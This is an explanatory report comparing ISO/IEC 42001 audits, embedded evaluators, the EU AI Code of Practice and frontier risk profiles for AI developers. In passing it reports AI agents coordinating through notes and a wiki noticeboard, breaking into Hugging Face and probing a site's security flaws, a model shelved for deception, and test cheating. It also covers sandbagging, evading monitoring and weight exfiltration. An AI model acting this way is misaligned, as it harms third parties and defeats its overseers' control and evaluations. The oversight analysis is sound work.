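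Outsiders can complain to a certification body about a client it has certified, and the body must then consider whether the client's management system is effective. Hugging Face could in principle have complained about OpenAI in July 2026, had it known which body certified OpenAI. The certification body would then have decided with both companies how much of the matter to make public.

### Audit time for a company like Alder

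ISO/IEC 42006 measures audits in auditor-days. Two auditors who spend a whole day interviewing the same person normally count as one auditor-day, according to European Accreditation's *Question 50.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.1.4* (2025). The number of auditor-days depends first on how many people work on the AI life cycle. The National Standards Authority of Ireland, which certifies organisations, then adjusts that number by a percentage for factors such as complex systems, high-risk uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

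The annex with the figures is not free to read, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. Suppose Alder has 150 people working on AI. It trains, sells and uses its own models, so it falls in the column for clients with several roles, which gives 17.5 auditor-days. This is very likely the figure for the initial audit, though Sensiba does not specify. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long, which is just under six auditor-days for Alder. Two auditors working separately would finish in three days, including writing their report.

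If Alder released seven models in a year and the auditors spent a third of their time on those releases, they would have a little over two hours for each. That might be enough time to read a risk assessment and question the person who approved it, but hardly enough to examine the evaluations behind it as well.

A real frontier developer employs far more people than Alder, and Sensiba's table stops at 175. Audit time grows more slowly than headcount, though. A team of ten with several roles needs 6.5 auditor-days, and a team of 175 needs less than three times as many. The certification body must also take account of a client's complexity and risks, which could justify a much longer audit.

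### Anthropic's releases since January 2025

Anthropic is the best-documented case, although it has published only its first audit milestone, the certification it announced on 13 January 2025. The later dates in the table are approximate deadlines inferred from the rules, assuming that the certification body made its decision shortly before the announcement and that Anthropic has kept the certificate. The audits may have happened earlier.

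| Date | Models | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Certificate announced |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| January 2026 | | Latest date for first surveillance audit (inferred) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
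| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| January 2027 | | Latest date for second surveillance audit (inferred) |
| January 2028 | | Latest date for recertification (inferred) |

Anthropic released seven models in the first year of the certificate and at least seven more by the end of September 2026. The list is incomplete and omits Claude Opus 4.7, for example. If the first surveillance audit was in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in use for about eleven months before an auditor had a scheduled chance to review its risk assessment.

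The industry as a whole moves at a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that the leading model keeps its place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven models would take the lead between one yearly audit and the next, though a few long stays at the top would lower the number. Because the leaders come from different companies, the figure is a better guide to how quickly an auditor's knowledge of the frontier goes out of date than to how many models one developer will release.

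Models' capabilities also grow between audits. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the time horizon of frontier models, or the length of task they can manage, doubles roughly every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year. If Alder's best model could manage one-hour tasks at one audit, its successor could manage eight-hour tasks by the next. A doubling every six months would give only a fourfold increase. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol is another reason to be careful with the newest figures.

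A safeguard can stop working as tasks get longer, although eight times the time horizon does not mean eight times the risk. For example, if Alder relies on an engineer to check the agent's work after every task, that engineer might once have reviewed an hour of work at a time and would now have to review a full day's.

### Reassessment between visits

Clause 8.2 of the standard addresses changes between audits. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it requires a risk assessment at planned intervals "or when significant changes are proposed or occur". If a developer does this properly, it will have assessed each important model before the auditors arrive, and they need only check that it did.

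The word "or" slightly weakens the clause, because a developer could argue that one planned assessment a year is enough, although the second half of the clause would then have no purpose. The parallel clause on impact assessments, 8.4, covers proposed changes but not changes that occur without being proposed. If Alder discovers after release that its model is unexpectedly good at hacking, it should therefore repeat its risk assessment, but it could postpone the impact assessment, even though that is where the clauses mention misuse.

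The developer also decides which changes are significant, because the standard does not define "significant". Alder might count every newly trained model, every new tool and every extension of a model's access to computers. Birch might count only new products, and treat putting a better model into an existing product as maintenance. An auditor could challenge Birch most easily if its own tests showed that the new model was a major advance, or if it advertised the model as one.

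Version numbers would be a poor way to judge whether a change is significant. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a small update to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor and shelved it. A developer that skipped the assessment for minor versions would have missed this kind of change.

The clauses that NABCB reproduces call for "appropriate sampling" without specifying how many releases auditors must examine. Suppose Birch made seven releases in a year and failed to reassess the risk for one of them. An auditor who picked two at random would have a 29 per cent chance of finding the failure, rising to 57 per cent with four. Auditors can improve on this by choosing the releases that look riskiest. They can also ask for a list showing when Birch assessed and released each model. With seven models, checking every date takes a few minutes, so auditors need to sample only to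 judge the quality of the assessments.

It is harder for an audit to produce a finding before deployment. If releases fall evenly through the year, the next yearly audit comes six months after a release on average, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical only 25 days after warning that it might be. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a one in fifteen chance of falling in that period. Even then, the auditor could not have blocked the release. The certification body can suspend a certificate for serious or persistent failures, but the developer may still sell the model.

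An audit finding can still be useful after a model's release. If auditors discover that Birch's head of product approves releases without reading the test results, Birch can fix this before it releases the next model.

The rules require at least one surveillance audit a year but allow more frequent checks. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certification body request documents from its client between visits, so Alder's certification body could ask for each new model's risk assessment a week before release. ISO/IEC 42006 supports such a request because it requires the body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems. The obstacle is commercial, since Alder pays for the audits and could switch to a certification body that asks for less.

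Alder could also have its internal auditors check every release before deployment, since Clause 9.2 lets it set their timetable. They would be quick and would know the systems well, but as Alder's employees they would be less independent than outside auditors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. On 29 September they signed a voluntary White House document, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that all six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That wording is loose enough for a certified company to argue that its ISO auditor already qualifies.

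Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the plan lets evaluators observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. They could therefore notice a problem while a model is still in training.

Faculty's independence is open to question. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The rules for the yearly audit are stricter on this point. Companies also pay their ISO auditors, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies from selling those companies advice on managing AI.

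Publication has been contentious too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

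The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and one of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

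OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
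- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, training data and OpenAI's monitoring records. If all six people work full-time, they will spend about 500 working days in total on these claims, compared with six auditor-days for Alder's surveillance audit. OpenAI is much larger than Alder, so its own audits are presumably longer, but they would still be far shorter than Apollo's work.

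Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An ISO auditor's report normally goes only to the client, so the public would learn more from even a redacted Apollo report.

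Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. It is also a four-month pilot, and OpenAI could replace the models Apollo studied soon after it ends. More access doesn't solve the problems of testing either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from an evaluation beyond the specific setting tested.

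Illinois bill SB 315 provides for yearly audits. A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary promise, but a yearly audit required by law would leave the same gap between visits as a surveillance audit.

Embedded evaluators and ISO auditors could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If Apollo found during training that a model tried to evade monitoring, OpenAI would learn of it in time to act. At the next surveillance audit, an auditor with no expertise in deceptive models could ask who received the finding, what they decided and whether they decided before the release.

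## What does the EU Code of Practice demand that the standard does not?

Embedded evaluators work under agreements that a developer can let lapse, but developers of the most capable models also have legal duties under the EU AI Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001, but a regulator oversees its signatories.

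### Who has signed, and what signing does

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and could spread widely. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the threshold rises as models improve. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission of such a model.

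The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them.

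Sources differ slightly on what a company gains by signing the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues write more cautiously that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission calls the Code an adequate voluntary tool and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

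The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has stronger powers than a certification body, which can at most withdraw a certificate. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

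The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a request does not in itself establish a breach, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October.

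The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for*). A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore know where to complain about a developer without first finding out who certified it.

### The ten commitments beside the clauses

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. The table compares each with the nearest text in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001, assuming that the developer has adopted the relevant Annex A controls.

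| Commitment in the Code | What a signatory must do | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a state-of-the-art safety framework, give it to the AI Office and reassess it at least every 12 months | 5.2 and 9.3: a policy, and management reviews at intervals the developer sets |
| 2. Risk identification | Examine four named risks, search for others and write scenarios for each | 6.1.2 and 6.1.4: a process for finding risks, without a list |
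| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release | 6.1.2 and 9.1: assess consequences and, where applicable, likelihood; choose what to measure |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set measurable tiers of capability, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | 6.1.1 and 6.1.3: the developer's own criteria; a manager accepts the remaining risk |
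| 5. Safety mitigations | Use safeguards that hold up against fine-tuning and trick prompts | 6.1.3 and 8.3: choose controls and verify that the treatment works |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model's weights against defined kinds of attacker | No control; Annex B mentions model stealing |
| 7. Model reports | Report to the AI Office on each model and keep the report up to date | A.6.2.7: decide what documentation authorities need and provide it |
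| 8. Responsibilities | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk, with resources for each | 5.3, 7.1 and A.3.2: assign roles and provide resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | 10.2, A.8.4 and A.8.5: correct failures, plan how to tell users, know the reporting duties |
| 10. Documentation | Keep key records for at least ten years after release and publish summaries where necessary | 7.5 and A.5.3: control documents; keep impact assessments for a period the developer defines |

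Companies that already publish a safety framework will recognize the first commitment, but it adds deadlines. A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. In the framework, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest capability tier any of its models has reached. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require such forecasts.

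Under the Code, the developer still sets its own security goal, but that goal must at least protect against a private group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also protect against insiders, including AI models, so a signatory has to guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

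The commitment on responsibilities would change how Birch, the less strict of the two hypothetical developers, makes decisions. Birch's head of product could still manage the risk, because the Code gives heads of product and research as examples of suitable managers. But under the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient, another executive with no responsibility for products or research must monitor the work, and a board committee or independent body must oversee it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, focuses on this division of roles because it most needs clarification.

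### Four risks that every signatory must examine

A developer following ISO/IEC 42001 could honestly overlook a serious danger. A signatory cannot overlook these four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

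The fourth seems to have had an effect already. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and when it returned to the subject in 2026, it used the Code's term, "harmful manipulation".

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. The examples they have to draw on include threats to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and sexual abuse material.

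The Code is also much more specific than Annex C of the standard about where risks come from. Its list of a model's possible tendencies includes misalignment with human intent, "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another and then broke into Hugging Face. A developer using this list would have had reason to expect such behaviour under two entries, colluding and lawlessness.

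The Code also limits how a developer may accept the four risks it names. For each one, a signatory must define tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It may add estimates of likelihood but cannot rely on them alone. The low likelihood score that Birch used to justify releasing its model would not be enough under the Code.

### Evaluations of a stated quality

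Clause 9.1 of the standard requires methods that ensure "valid results" without explaining what makes a result valid. The Code of Practice says evaluations need internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting. A developer might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs and evidence that the test answers were not in the training data. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers with the same materials should also be able to reproduce the results.

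One suggested way to show internal validity is to read the records of what a model did during a test. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why this is useful. The model's measured time horizon depended on which attempts METR recognised as cheating.

The Code requires testers to try to bring out everything the model can do. They must match the efforts of people who might misuse it, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that tested only its public model, with all its refusals in place, could satisfy the guidance in Annex B of the standard but not these requirements.

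The Code also describes suitable testers, who might have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, have worked in the field for three years, or have developed a widely used evaluation method. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. By comparison, a surveillance audit of the whole management system at Alder, the stricter hypothetical developer, would take only about six auditor-days.

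Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model, or the developer searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, a signatory must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Auditors who certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 report to that company.

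Under these requirements, a developer could still argue over what counts as the state of the art, but that argument would be about the quality of a test. Under the standard, an auditor might first have to establish that the developer needs to run one.

### A report to the AI Office for each model

A certified developer keeps its risk assessments and shows auditors a sample of them, while a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model in the EU. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version without delay.

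The report must explain in detail why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all the results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Random selection keeps the developer from picking examples that make its model look safe. The report also describes the safeguards and their limits, any available reports by outside evaluators, and how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

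A signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as an incident, a new tool for the model or a better method of testing. If the signatory is deliberately changing a released model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The AI Office must receive each update within five business days of its approval.

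This timetable follows model releases much more closely than a yearly audit does. If the Code's reporting rules had applied throughout the first year of Anthropic's certificate, the AI Office would have received a report on each of the seven models released that year, around the day of its release. The Code does, however, allow one report to cover several closely related models.

However, the developer does not need the AI Office to approve the report before release. If the AI Office disagrees with the developer's reasoning, it may have to act when people are already using the model, which would be too late for a model with published weights.

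The Code is also weak on models that never reach the market. It covers a model's whole life cycle, including development, and requires lighter tests at chosen points, but it ties the Model Report to release in the EU. A developer would not have to write one for a research model it never releases, such as the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### A cyber incident from day one

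The Code sets four deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

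The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 explains that laws and contracts can specify which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly, but it gives no deadlines of its own.

Suppose Alder has signed the Code and holds a certificate for the whole company. On day 1, staff discover that Alder's software-repair agent has used a customer's password to break into another firm and copy that firm's database. The agent had no permission to do this, so the event is also a nonconformity under the standard. Alder resolves the incident on day 40.

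| Day | What the Code requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five-day period begins | Control the failure and deal with its consequences (10.2) |
| 6 | First report due | Nothing by this date, unless a law, a contract or Alder's own plan sets one (A.8.4) |
| 34 | Interim report due if the first arrived on day 6, then another every four weeks until Alder resolves the incident | Find the cause and check whether the same fault exists elsewhere; no date (10.2) |
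| 100 | Final report due, 60 days after Alder resolved the incident | Review whether the remedy worked and keep records; no date (10.2) |

Alder's first report must give the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's role. It must also describe Alder's response and any action Alder recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis and any pattern of near misses can come in a later report. If the agent had caused serious and irreversible disruption at a power company, the first report would have been due on day 3.

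Alder's management system would help it meet these deadlines, because Alder would struggle to reconstruct the chain of events in five days without logs, or without knowing who should collect them. The standard is also more explicit than the Code about looking for the same fault elsewhere. But a certified developer that had not signed the Code could do all this work well and still wait a month before telling any regulator, if no law required it to report sooner.

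The Code's deadlines do not help if a developer is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January 2026 incident, so a five-day period would have started only then. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and social media, but that would not have revealed a break-in recorded only in a developer's own test logs.

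Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has reported on time, either. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una*. The report was about agents that had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Four security researchers had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some of the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

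### What a certified developer could reuse

The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as those standards cover its provisions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would prove little to the AI Office, but many of the records a developer keeps to obtain it would be useful.

Alder's internal audits could provide part of the assurance that the Code requires for Alder's board. Its records of staff competence could show that its evaluators are qualified. The minutes of its management reviews and its records of failures and corrections would be a good start on the yearly assessment of its framework, in which a signatory must list and explain cases where it did not follow its own rules. Its confidential channel for reporting concerns would count as evidence of the healthy risk culture that the Code calls for. Alder would still have to add the evaluations, the capability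 tiers and most of the security measures. If its certificate covered only the repair agent, it would also have fewer records of research and training.

The Code can in turn make an ISO audit stricter. If Alder includes the Code among the outside requirements its management system addresses, a late Model Report fails to meet one of Alder's own requirements, and its auditor can record a nonconformity without judging whether Alder has broken the law.

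The European quality-management standard published in July 2026 would not replace either document because, as CEPA explains, it is for providers of high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code only until a harmonised European standard for those models is published. ISO's draft guidance on generative AI is closer in subject but does not have the legal status of a harmonised standard.

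### Criticisms of the Code

The Code shares the standard's main weakness, which is that developers set their own acceptance criteria. It requires them to have one tier that the model has not reached, but this does not by itself stop them from going ahead. Birch could set its biology tier just above the results of its laboratory trial with novices. When a later model reached that tier, Birch could define a higher one and argue that its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

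A defender of the Code would reply that Birch has to justify its tier to a regulator. It must allow for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model, and hand over the results of the trial. If the AI Office finds the justification weak, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand stronger safeguards. Birch's ISO auditor, by contrast, could object only if the decision breached a clause of the standard or one of Birch's own rules. The reply is convincing if the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports critically and quickly enough to matter.

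The exemptions are also open to question. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model". Any model released before the Code's publication can qualify as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference on relevant tests, so developers at the frontier can seldom use the exemption for their best models. It could still cover a small model that behaves badly in a way such tests do not measure.

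Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta has not signed. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, which requires those whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's requests for information went to Chinese companies too. But the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" and sets no deadline in days. If Birch stayed out of the Code and reported a break-in on day 12, it could argue that the delay was reasonable, while Alder, as a signatory, would be six days late.

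## Can a frontier profile on top of the standard close the gaps?

Developers that do not join the Code might still accept similar requirements as part of ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A standards body could add these requirements through a profile, which supplements a general standard for one kind of organisation or technology. The profile would add particular risks, controls and tests to the general standard's cycle of planning, checking and correcting.

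NIST, the American standards agency, already does this in computer security. *Cyber AI Profiles*, by Farmer and Abutouq, explains that NIST's draft profile of December 2025 adds AI-related risks to the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST is also writing overlays, which adjust an existing list of controls to one kind of use. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* mentions generative, predictive and agentic AI as examples of such uses. A bank that fine-tunes a fraud model and a company that runs coding agents could then start from the same security controls and adapt them differently.

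### The privacy extension of 2019

ISO and IEC have built a certifiable extension to a standard before. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, but a company can secure its customers' data and still collect far more than it needs. In 2019 the two bodies published ISO/IEC 27701, which extended the security standard to privacy. A company could be certified to the extension only together with ISO/IEC 27001.

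The extension added 49 controls, 31 for organisations that decide why to process personal data and 18 for those that process it on someone else's behalf. It also required companies to read "information security" in ISO/IEC 27001 as including privacy, and to consider the people whose data they held in their risk assessments. A frontier extension could similarly change clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 to require that a developer's risk criteria include certain limits.

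The second edition, from October 2025, no longer depends on ISO/IEC 27001. It has its own full set of management clauses, so a company that wants only the privacy certificate does not have to build a security management system first. The standard was an extension for about six years before it became separate.

### Two openings in the clauses

A developer can adopt a profile without any change to ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 6.1.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition allows the developer to take extra controls from existing sources, which could include an entire published profile.

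This opening would do little to restrain Birch, the less strict of the two hypothetical developers. Birch rated the risk of biological misuse as acceptable, so it needs no extra controls and can leave the profile out of its Statement of Applicability.

Clause 4.2 offers a better route because it covers what others require of the developer. A hospital group could make the profile a condition of buying Birch's model, or a legislature could write it into law. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, three US states have already enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks. Once Birch has included such a requirement in its management system, an auditor can hold Birch to it, as with the EU Code, regardless of Birch's own risk score.

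Birch still chooses which requirements to address, although it could hardly leave out a law that applied to it. A requirement also has to be in writing before a company can build it into a procedure, but ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

### What the Berkeley and NIST profiles add

The nearest thing to a frontier profile is the University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025). It adapts two sets of voluntary guidance, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Version 1.1, from January 2025, sets out nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it.

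Several of those steps cover subjects that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the developer. The developer should identify foreseeable misuse, including help with biological weapons, and use adversarial testing to look for dangerous capabilities. It should also set risk-tolerance thresholds and track important risks, even when nobody can measure them yet. It should review all of this before each major investment in development and before release. Version 1.1 also has more on protecting model weights and on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in a test of its dangerous capabilities.

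A developer should also take on the risk tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. The parcel company with the chat assistant could not sensibly test the underlying model for knowledge of pathogens, so under this principle the model's developer should do it.

The developer sets its own thresholds, which is the profile's weak point. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice that development and deployment should safely stop when there are catastrophic risks, until the developer can manage them, but Birch would deny that its risk is catastrophic. Members of the Berkeley team have argued in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that such standards should include criteria for unacceptable risk, and that regulators should enforce them. Their research centre published a 67-page companion profile for AI agents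 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

NIST's own Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, also builds on the AI Risk Management Framework. It suggests more than 200 actions for 12 risks, which include help with chemical and biological weapons as well as everyday problems such as false answers and copyright breaches. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) rates the profile strong on actions across a system's life and on continuous monitoring, but notes that organisations must still design their own guardrails for running agents. The profile lists more things to consider than Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not specify when a developer should stop.

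### Campos and colleagues' risk budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with how much risk a developer may take. It borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power rather than extending any one standard, and it mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as something developers could draw on.

A developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as the yearly probability of a given amount of harm. It then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get past them. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. Once the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they do.

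In an invented example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a stated level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and safeguards) determine the third. A simplified calculation for biological misuse shows how:

extra successful attacks expected per year = n × u × (1 − s)

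Here n is the number of serious attempts a year, u is the increase in each attempt's chance of success if the model helped without restriction, and s is the share of that help the safeguards block. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 a year, experts expect two attempts a year, and u is 0.02. Without safeguards, n × u is 0.04, so the safeguards must block at least 75 per cent of the help. If the next model raises u to 0.05, they must block at least 90 per cent.

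But if the experts are wrong and there are ten attempts a year, even the first model needs safeguards that block 95 per cent. Nobody knows n with much confidence, and Birch's low likelihood score rested on the same kind of guess. Under this framework, Birch would at least have to write down the guess and the tolerance, so an expert could dispute either number.

Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to quantify how a model's capabilities translate into risk. Commenting on NIST's draft guidance for models with both civilian and military uses, GovAI opposed basing release decisions on a comparison between estimated risk and a risk threshold. It wanted the guidance to allow for capability thresholds too. For biology, capability thresholds seem the safer choice until risk estimates improve.

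Two other parts of the framework would transfer easily to a profile. One separates the senior manager who owns a risk from the chief risk officer who challenges that manager's decisions. The other puts most of the work before the final training run, when no release date is pressing.

The framework's criteria are also concrete enough for an outsider to apply to a published policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) applied them to the policies of 12 developers. It gave one developer 16 per cent for turning its risk tolerance into measurable limits, because the developer named benchmarks without defining thresholds for them.

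### Standards projects in 2026

No standards body appears to be writing a frontier profile for ISO/IEC 42001. The closest project is INCITS 594, a separate framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, invited people to help write it in June 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks. Six days later ANSI (2026) called the framework "newly approved", which probably means the project had been approved, since INCITS had only just asked for contributors.

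The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the INCITS project. It had already argued that frontier models need their own treatment. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) says that testing under frontier frameworks often involves far more sophisticated threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) than testing of other AI.

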